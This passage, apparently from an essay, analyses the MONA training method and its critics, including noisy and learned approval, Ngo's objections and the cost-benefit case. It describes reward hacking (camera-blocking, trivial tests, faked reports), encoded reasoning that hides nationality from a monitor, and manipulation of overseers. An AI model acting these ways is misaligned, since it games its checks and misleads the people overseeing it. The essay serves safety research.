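A designer can leave the approval alone and lengthen the optimization horizon. Farquhar and colleagues call this $M$-step myopia. Training credits an action with the rewards of the next few steps, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r^I_i + \gamma\, r^I_{i+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{M} r^I_{i+M} + r^A_{i+M+1} \right].$$

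This formula contains $M+1$ environment rewards. In the experiments, however, a horizon of 1 means MONA and a horizon equal to the episode length means ordinary RL. The numbers below use that convention.

The formula adds approval only once, at the end of the horizon, because adding it at every step would reward the agent for delaying success. In the gridworld, a position six steps from success has an approval of about 0.95. An agent that received this at every step would do best by wandering near the hole, because pushing in the box ends the episode and the agent would get no more approval. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that this kind of failure can happen in general when people use a Q-function as the reward for each step and ordinary RL adds up those rewards.

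Discounting also shortens an agent's horizon, but without a sharp cutoff. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight. Even at $\gamma = 0.5$ it keeps 0.1%, so a large enough reward could still be a real incentive. $M$-step myopia can leave rewards within the horizon at full weight while removing all weight from those beyond it.

Rewards beyond an action's horizon can still influence it indirectly. Suppose a task has three steps and the horizon is 2. Training credits the second step with the third step's reward, so the agent learns a second step that prepares for the third. Training then rewards the first step partly according to how well it works with that second step, so the third step's reward indirectly affects the first step. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but think it is probably more benign than crediting the first step with the third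 step's reward directly.

A horizon of 2 would restore credit for a clarifying question that helps in the next turn. It would also turn both of MONA's language-model tasks into ordinary RL, because their episodes have only two steps. Only the gridworld has episodes long enough for a horizon between one step and the full episode.

### Horizon and noise in the gridworld

With exact approval, longer horizons made the gridworld agent more likely to block the camera and push in both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues then made the overseer less reliable by adding normally distributed noise to its approval, with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon that gave strong performance without any hacking.

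In one comparison, the noise level $\varepsilon$ was 0.9, while a step in the right direction scores only about 0.02 more than a step in the wrong one (0.94 against 0.92 in the earlier example). If the errors for two positions are independent, approval that noisy picks the better step about 51% of the time. A longer horizon helps because the agent can then reach the real reward for pushing in a box, which doesn't depend on the overseer.

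The researchers also tried leaving out approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. Very noisy approval may have been worse because random errors sometimes favour a position from which the camera is easy to block.

A safe and useful horizon existed in these tests because pushing in one box takes fewer steps than blocking the camera and pushing in two. The researchers varied this gap by using four semi-translucent boxes and changing whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without producing it. Enlarging the grid lengthened both the task and the hack, and the overall pattern stayed the same. The researchers caution that designers usually won't know how many steps a hack takes and will have to guess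 conservatively.

For many informing actions, there may be no horizon that rewards the honest action without also rewarding the hack. An honest test and a faked one take the same number of steps and produce their benefits at the same time, so any horizon long enough to reward one also rewards the other. Rewarding a note that saves someone a day's work three weeks later would take a longer horizon than rewarding most hacks.

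Lindner's advice on step size has the same problem. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research task, this might mean letting the agent work for an hour and then asking whether its approach is good, whereas ordinary RL would let it work for a day and evaluate the result. After an hour, overseers can reward a quick experiment for what it found, but the agent could also do quite a lot of harm in that time. Lindner expects designers to need both threat modelling and tests of their overseers to find out how much.

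### One step earns 91, two steps earn −91

Lengthening the horizon doesn't even guarantee more reward. The following rewards lie behind the earlier example in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent −91:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after one step | Total after two | Total after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

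Each agent takes the path with the higher total at its own horizon. A designer who lengthens the horizon to recover helpful plans could therefore lose others that the shorter-horizon agent had found by luck.

The same thing can happen with hacks. If the preparatory steps for a long hack happen to earn high reward within the horizon, the agent learns those steps and may then find the rest of the hack. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say they can't simply prove that a horizon of $M$ rules out hacks longer than $M$, but they expect such accidents to be rare because long hacks are hard to discover.

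### Seeing the next state

Approval can also depend on outcomes to a much smaller degree. For example, the overseer of the table-booking agent could see the page that a click opens before rating the click. The overseer can then reward actions whose value becomes clear immediately afterwards, such as following a badly labelled link or trying a search term that turns out to find the right document.

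The blog post commenter who recommended this thought the agent would still be of some use without it. If a distracted overseer approves of clicking on "Menu", the sensible next action is to go back, and an overseer who can see the history is unlikely to repeat the mistake straight away. The agent would waste some clicks but still get the table. For agents that act in very small units, he suggested making each step much larger, perhaps a hundred clicks.

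The added risk also looks small when the environment produces the result. The page appears before the agent acts again, so the agent can't combine two actions to influence the rating. MONA's theorem already leaves the agent with an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, so basing the rating on that result adds no new incentive. Doing so is riskier when the agent writes the result itself, as with the faked test report.

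### Letting the agent explain itself

An explanation lets the overseer use the agent's foresight without making approval depend on outcomes, as the note about the three crashes did. But the agent can also get approval by writing a false note.

One commenter on the blog post suggested using debate to make this harder for a model that reasons over many steps. A person sees a problem, its intended solution, the model's reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and chooses between them. AI debaters argue for each step. One might point out that an impressive step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an irrelevant one could contain a hidden message. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and its scores train the approval model.

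The commenter wants the person to mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one, and favour several smaller steps that reach the same conclusion. By design, this restores credit only for difficult ideas that the model can break into pieces the person can understand. The commenter acknowledged that the scheme depends on the person and the debaters together being hard to fool, and thought this was safe to assume for models below superhuman level with less than a million tokens of reasoning.

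### An overseer who learns from experience

Real overseers remember how earlier projects went, so even an overseer who never looks at an action's results before rating it might use the results of past episodes to forecast better in later ones.

This could restore a lot of credit fairly quickly. Suppose the overseer expects the redesign to be worth 4 when it is really worth 10, and moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the actual result after each redesign. The forecast rises to 4.6 after one redesign and 5.14 after two, which is enough to beat the patch. The agent may well try the redesign twice early in training. Similarly, an overseer who sees plan B pass nine tests out of ten will stop believing that it has a 20% chance.

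But an overseer who learns from measured results will also learn from wrong ones. Faked reports appear to earn 9 every time, so the forecast for them climbs towards 9. If the overseer keeps adjusting every forecast to match the rewards that follow, the approval eventually becomes the Q-function of the measured reward, and the agent ends up with the incentives of ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues exclude step rewards reverse-engineered from outcomes, and an approval model trained on old results seems to produce rewards of that kind.

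A discussion under the blog post reached a similar conclusion about a different proposal. A reader suggested having a weaker, trusted model make the decisions while a stronger model learns to give advice that the weaker one likes. The weaker model could learn over time which ideas work. One reply called this "pretty fatal", because a weaker model trained to succeed at the task learns to accept all of the stronger model's advice and no longer constrains it.

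The reader disagreed, arguing that the stronger model is rewarded only for the weaker model's approval, not for success, so success can influence it only through what the weaker model can recognize. This fairly describes the early stages, when the weaker model still follows its original values. Another commenter answered that the stronger model would eventually suggest whatever maximizes reward and the weaker model would do it. With only a little training, the weaker model would partly follow its original values and partly pursue long-term reward, and nobody could say exactly how much of each. The commenter felt safer with a little training than with a lot, "but not a lot safer", and would try it if plain MONA proved not capable enough.

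The outcome may depend on whether the overseer finds out why an episode went well. A person who investigates a surprising success and finds that a redesign removed the common cause of three crashes can approve of the next redesign for a reason unrelated to the score. If they find a faked report instead, they can disapprove of the next faked report. A model that only fits forecasts to scores can't distinguish the two successes.

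### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried training an overseer on past episodes of the camera gridworld. His paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, appeared in March 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. It starts from the MONA team's released results, quoted earlier, in which ordinary RL hacked in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath took these rates from the released files, so they confirm what the team reported but are not an independent replication of the training.

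He then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled episodes. For a given time, position and action, one predicts how likely the agent is to end up doing the task as intended, and the other how likely it is to end up hacking. The approval is the difference:

$$r^A = P(\text{intended}) - P(\text{hacked}).$$

He varied the horizon, the amount of data for the classifiers and the method for calibrating their probabilities. The best agent with learned approval had a horizon of 1. It never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

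The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% cannot be attributed to replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one, because Heath's agents also trained for far fewer steps. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. The best agent had 1,536, while the original runs lasted about a million, roughly 650 times as many. Most of his results also come from a single run.

The agent's average return was −0.363, which suggests it was still a beginner, since an agent that wanders until the 50-step limit gets −0.5. If it ran out of time in the 88.1% of cases where it didn't do the task, it took about 35 steps when it succeeded. It hadn't learned to push a box into the hole efficiently, let alone to block the camera first. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, and Heath himself says that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He thinks longer training could either improve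 performance or bring back the hack.

The experiment also gives the overseer information that MONA is supposed to do without. Training the second classifier requires labels for which past episodes were hacks. These are easy to get in a gridworld, where the program can count the boxes, but MONA is meant for cases where people can't recognize a hack. Without those labels, the obvious substitute is to train the classifier on observed reward, which is higher for the hack.

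Heath proposes repeating the runs with about a million steps each, and adding approval based on letting the overseer or the agent finish the episode. Those runs would be the first to compare several of the six constructions in one environment. Measuring the helpful behaviour that each one restores would also require a useful early action that the overseer underrates, which Camera Dropbox doesn't have.

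## Whether the safety gained is worth the loss

The best agent in Heath's runs never hacked, but it seldom finished the task, so it would be of little use. A more capable MONA agent would be more useful, but its training would still give no credit for plans the overseer can't foresee or for many actions that inform the overseer. The safety gained is also less certain than the theorem about control incentives suggests, because the theorem covers only what training rewards. An agent also has habits from before that training, and it may have aims that nobody rewarded.

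### Short-sighted training and far-sighted agents

Besides objecting to the burden on the overseer, Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. An overseer approves of actions that should turn out well in the long run, so an agent that can work out the long-run effects of its actions will be better at choosing ones the overseer approves of. Training can favour that ability even if it doesn't pass any reward back from later steps.

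He compared an agent trained by ordinary RL with a myopic agent whose approval for each action equals the total reward expected to follow it. Both do best by working out which actions lead to the most reward, so the same kind of planning helps both.

Ngo's formula for turning approval into a reward, given earlier, makes the same point in the other direction. It takes an action's score $M(s,a)$ and subtracts the best score available at the next step. An ordinary agent that values the next step at its best score adds the same amount back:

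$$M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a') = M(s,a).$$

In the program-repair example, an accurate overseer's scores are 0.8 for reproducing the bug and 0.5 for guessing. The best scores at the next step are 0.8 and 0.3. Subtracting these next-step scores leaves rewards of 0 and 0.2, the same rewards that ordinary RL started with.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety by itself. In the camera gridworld, the same conversion would turn the MONA agent's scores into a reward that ordinary RL could maximize without blocking the camera. The safety there comes from the expert's judgment, and the short horizon stops the faulty reward for a second box from outweighing that judgment.

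One reader thought the equivalence proved too much, because even randomly assigned scores for actions could be converted into a reward, and an agent that maximized this reward would behave randomly. The danger depends on how overseers decide what to approve, not on whether the agent can be described as maximizing a long-term reward.

Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not lead to short-sighted thinking, especially in generally intelligent systems, and he didn't count such thinking as a major benefit of the method. His case for it relied on people being better at approving actions than at giving rewards. His example was a boat in a racing game that learned to go in circles because it was automatically rewarded for doing so. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved. Shah accepted that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have prevented it too, so the example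 is weak evidence for a short horizon.

Ngo and Shah also disagreed about whether an overseer would approve of an agent gaining power, which helps with almost any goal. Ngo imagined an overseer who approves of actions that should lead to more berries, and who will therefore approve of gaining power if that does. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo answered that a reward could penalize the same behaviour, if people were equally able to notice it.

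### Influence over the ratings

The equivalence fails when an agent can interfere with its own training. Suppose an action adds 0.2 to the agent's reward at each of the next ten steps. Ordinary RL gives the action 2 units of extra credit, and MONA gives it none.

Ngo accepted this difference but doubted it would matter much. With basic precautions, an agent that explores at random is very unlikely to discover how to rewrite the code that trains it. An agent that does rewrite the code probably already wanted to, and he didn't expect a short horizon to do much to prevent that desire. He called this line of thought very speculative.

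Attacks on the training code plausibly require a lot of understanding, but many hacks require much less. The coding agent in the MONA experiments weakened its own evaluation by writing trivial tests, and the reward from the second step reinforced this behavior. Ngo found the case for myopia somewhat more persuasive when the agent can influence a human supervisor. The agent can manipulate the supervisor a little, get a little more reward, and so learn to do it more.

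Even so, he thought an overseer able to train a competitive myopic agent would be open to the same manipulation. In his example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda in it. The overseer judges the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda influences the overseer to rate that paragraph slightly higher. The higher rating reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate.

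The overseer could try to avoid this by predicting the book only roughly. But Ngo thought that useful work often needs more detailed forecasts than persuasion does. Someone overseeing the construction of a rocket may have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need. Ngo thought it unlikely that an overseer's forecasts could be detailed enough for that and still too vague to reproduce the propaganda.

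When Filan raised this example, David Lindner agreed that such a strategy could be optimal even under myopic training, but he thought training was much less likely to find it, because the argument assumes a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseer. Filan was less sure, since training might reach the strategy through small accidental steps if they are easy to find and the overseer is easy to fool.

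Ngo's comparison between rockets and propaganda seems too strict. Without imagining every sentence of a book, an overseer can predict that it will contain propaganda and disapprove of it, whether or not it would sell. But the overseer still has to recognize the propaganda, and the agent gets approval if the overseer sees only a likely bestseller.

### Habits that survive

A MONA agent may still hack over several steps if it has goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They add in their blog post that reinforcement learning might select an agent for its other good qualities, and that this agent might also happen to think it's a great idea to commit its future selves to its own goals.

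A reader of the post compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation looks after only its own interests, with each step of the agent a little like a generation. A generation may still predict that the next one will undo its policies, and try to limit what its successors can do. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the overseer is supposed to keep the steps working towards the same long-term plan, but that such conflicts could arise if the overseer was bad enough.

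The best evidence that MONA can change existing behaviour is the gridworld run described earlier, in which an agent that had always blocked the camera unlearned the hack. The published curve shows the trial with the highest observed reward out of three, though the other two looked similar.

The conditions were favourable because the overseer's approval was exact, so every step of the detour scored slightly worse than a step towards the hole. Under MONA, an agent that found the camera already blocked would still receive a reward of 1 for pushing in a second box. The training worked because it removed the steps that led to the camera being blocked. It does not discourage a bad habit that the overseer rates as highly as the good alternative.

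A language model trained on human writing will already have learned that people keep records, report problems and ask questions when a request is unclear, and MONA may leave much of that in place. The loan agent wrote informative summaries although it got no credit for their later use, and Lindner thought this probably came from the model's existing tendencies. In early versions of the coding task, the model tried to hack so rarely that ordinary RL and MONA both produced well-behaved agents.

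Myopic approval training may also leave some hacking in place. A good habit, such as keeping a test record, slowly fades and a bad one, such as faking a report, grows if the overseer notices neither and training penalizes effort. Fortunately, people most easily recognize the habits, good or bad, that a model learned from other people. An overseer who looks at the work can approve of the record and disapprove of the faked report.

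The order of training therefore matters. If a developer uses MONA only after a long period of ordinary RL, the agent will start with whatever hacks it has already learned. Some of these may be strategies that no person would have thought of, which the overseer will find harder to rate below the alternatives. The camera run shows that switching to MONA late can work when the overseer knows what the agent should do at every step.

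### The authors' advice

Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. Those systems did little serious reward hacking, and the possible harm was limited, so developers would have given up performance for little protection. The researchers advised more monitoring first, so that developers who found a hack could change the reward and retrain.

This repair works only if someone notices the bad behaviour and finds a correction that doesn't damage the agent, and if the developer can replace the agent before it does serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues expected these conditions to fail as systems became more capable. They thought that once models seemed able to copy themselves, people should presume that some important hacks would escape detection or be impossible to repair. At that point MONA might be necessary, though not sufficient.

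A rough calculation shows why the same method can be a bad choice for one system and a good one for another. Let $c$ be the useful performance lost to MONA, $p$ the probability that ordinary RL teaches a harmful hack that other safeguards miss, $H$ the harm it would do, and $f$ the fraction of that expected harm that MONA prevents. MONA is worth its cost when

$$f\,p\,H > c.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that using MONA loses 5 units of benefit ($c$) and prevents half the harm ($f$). If developers would soon notice the hack and limit the harm to 50 units, $p$ has to be above 20% to justify MONA. If nobody would notice and the harm would reach 5,000 units, $p$ only has to be above 0.2%. Ngo's doubts about short-sighted training are reasons to expect a lower $f$, and an overseer who misses many good plans raises $c$.

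As an exception, the authors think a developer may need MONA even for a less capable system if a safety property is so important that even rare disguised failures are unacceptable, and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

For current training, the MONA paper also advises that if a reward includes a monitor's judgment, developers shouldn't optimize it over the full horizon unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. Leaving the monitor out may not prevent encoded reasoning, though, since the loan agent hid nationality even in a run that accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

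### Other ways to spend the performance

The calculation leaves out what other safety benefits a developer could get by accepting the same loss of performance. This question was the focus of a February 2025 discussion under a list of AI safety research directions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

One sceptic guessed that typical AI systems that companies might use to speed up safety research twentyfold wouldn't have invisible long-term hacking problems. He would therefore advise companies to accept the same loss of performance for other measures instead of MONA, such as using weaker models where possible or applying AI control, which tries to limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. He would change his advice if MONA reduced performance only very slightly, or if there were decent evidence that it solved invisible hacking with catastrophic consequences.

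One of MONA's authors replied that developers can miss a problem and still measure the drop in quality it causes. Suppose ordinary RL teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. The developers don't notice, and when the program later fails in use, they conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. If they then train another agent with MONA and its code has far fewer bugs, they learn that the second agent is better without knowing what was wrong with the first.

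The sceptic thought this was at least plausible. Developers might fix each failure separately without noticing that long-term optimization caused many of them. A realistic demonstration could persuade them to try MONA as a way to reduce bugs, a benefit that would be easier to show than a lower risk of catastrophe.

The example supports MONA only if the reward for speed arrives several steps after the agent writes the code, and the overseer sees no reason to prefer code without checks. If the agent gets that reward in the same step, leaving out the checks is a single-step hack, and MONA would reward it too. The comparison also depends on someone recording which agent's code caused which bugs. Developers can use those results to choose between training methods without using them as the reward for each action, although repeatedly choosing this way would bring back some pressure to look good.

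Another of the author's reasons for starting early is that the first attempt at MONA will probably go badly, because people won't yet know how to provide useful approval. A company that waits until it has a serious problem will therefore try a poor version and may conclude that the method doesn't work. This is a good argument for research, but it doesn't require anyone to use MONA in a product, and the author agreed that nobody should do so yet.

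They disagreed more about whether outsiders could help. The sceptic suggested that companies reveal enough about their training for outsiders to notice problems that long-term optimization might cause. MONA's author thought this would require drastically more openness, and would conflict with security and business interests unless very few people had access.

### Comparisons with milder optimization

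Some competing methods also limit how strongly training optimizes for reward. Filan described a conservative agent that believes rewards can range from zero to a billion but always receives at least 900 million. It has little reason to try anything unusual, because doing so could greatly reduce its reward. A quantilizer instead aims for, say, the 90th percentile of achievable reward, on the theory that the highest rewards probably come from hacks.

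Filan guessed that MONA would perform better than most conservative methods, since an overseer can approve of an unfamiliar but sensible plan. He expected a quantilizer to perform better still but to be harder to set up, because nobody knows in advance the percentile at which hacks begin. Lindner thought neither was clearly better. A designer can make either method more cautious, by lowering the quantilizer's percentile or shortening the MONA agent's horizon, so he wanted someone to compare them in practice.

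A quantilizer can credit a helpful test that no overseer understood, as long as episodes with the test do well but stay below the chosen percentile. However, it would also credit a modest hack that stays below that percentile. MONA's overseer might fail to see the test's value but at least has a chance to judge the steps of the hack.

### What would settle it

The three MONA environments can't settle the dispute about how much performance MONA loses, because their designers made hacking the strategy that earned the most reward. One reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The authors wanted such tests too, and expected multi-step RL on language models to have become easier since their own attempts, but said the core team had moved on to other work.

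Lindner was still hoping for such a test when he spoke to Filan in mid-2025. He suggested choosing a task for which people want the best possible agent, and then looking for the best way to apply MONA to it. Designers would have to try different kinds of approval to get good results. Heath's 2026 experiment used the gridworld again, so it doesn't resolve the question about realistic tasks.

Another reader asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked so well for training agents to use computers. One author replied that he could suggest ways for any AI company to do better, even at improving capabilities alone. That is a fair reason not to infer much from the lack of adoption, but it gives no reason to expect that MONA would be competitive.

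The advice from early 2025 needs checking against later systems, because agents have since become much more capable and work on longer tasks. Developers in 2026 shouldn't assume that hacks will be mild or easy to repair. But a serious hack doesn't automatically justify using MONA, since the agent may have learned it from the reward for a single step or from earlier training. To find out, a developer could train copies of the same model with short and long horizons, using the same ratings, and see which copies learn the hack.

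The comparison should include a careful evaluation that is not used in training, because a MONA agent could earn less training reward either by hacking less or by no longer doing useful things. The evaluation would need to run long enough to measure the delayed benefits of a test record or a note on a failed approach. Otherwise, it would understate the loss from using MONA.

Developers can combine myopic and ordinary training. Ngo ended his critique by favouring research that adds some myopic supervision to a mostly ordinary training process. For example, a company could use ordinary RL where it can check results thoroughly, and MONA for actions that affect the logs, tests and reports its overseers rely on. The model would still be rewarded for many discoveries that no overseer foresaw. The loss would fall on actions that inform the overseer, who would therefore have to think especially carefully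 about which records and tests to approve of.

Competition may determine how much performance developers are willing to give up. In the blog post, Sebastian Farquhar hopes that a coalition will support AI designs that stop short of maximum performance, as long as people feel confident that they can still have the good things they want from AI. He calls this a gamble.
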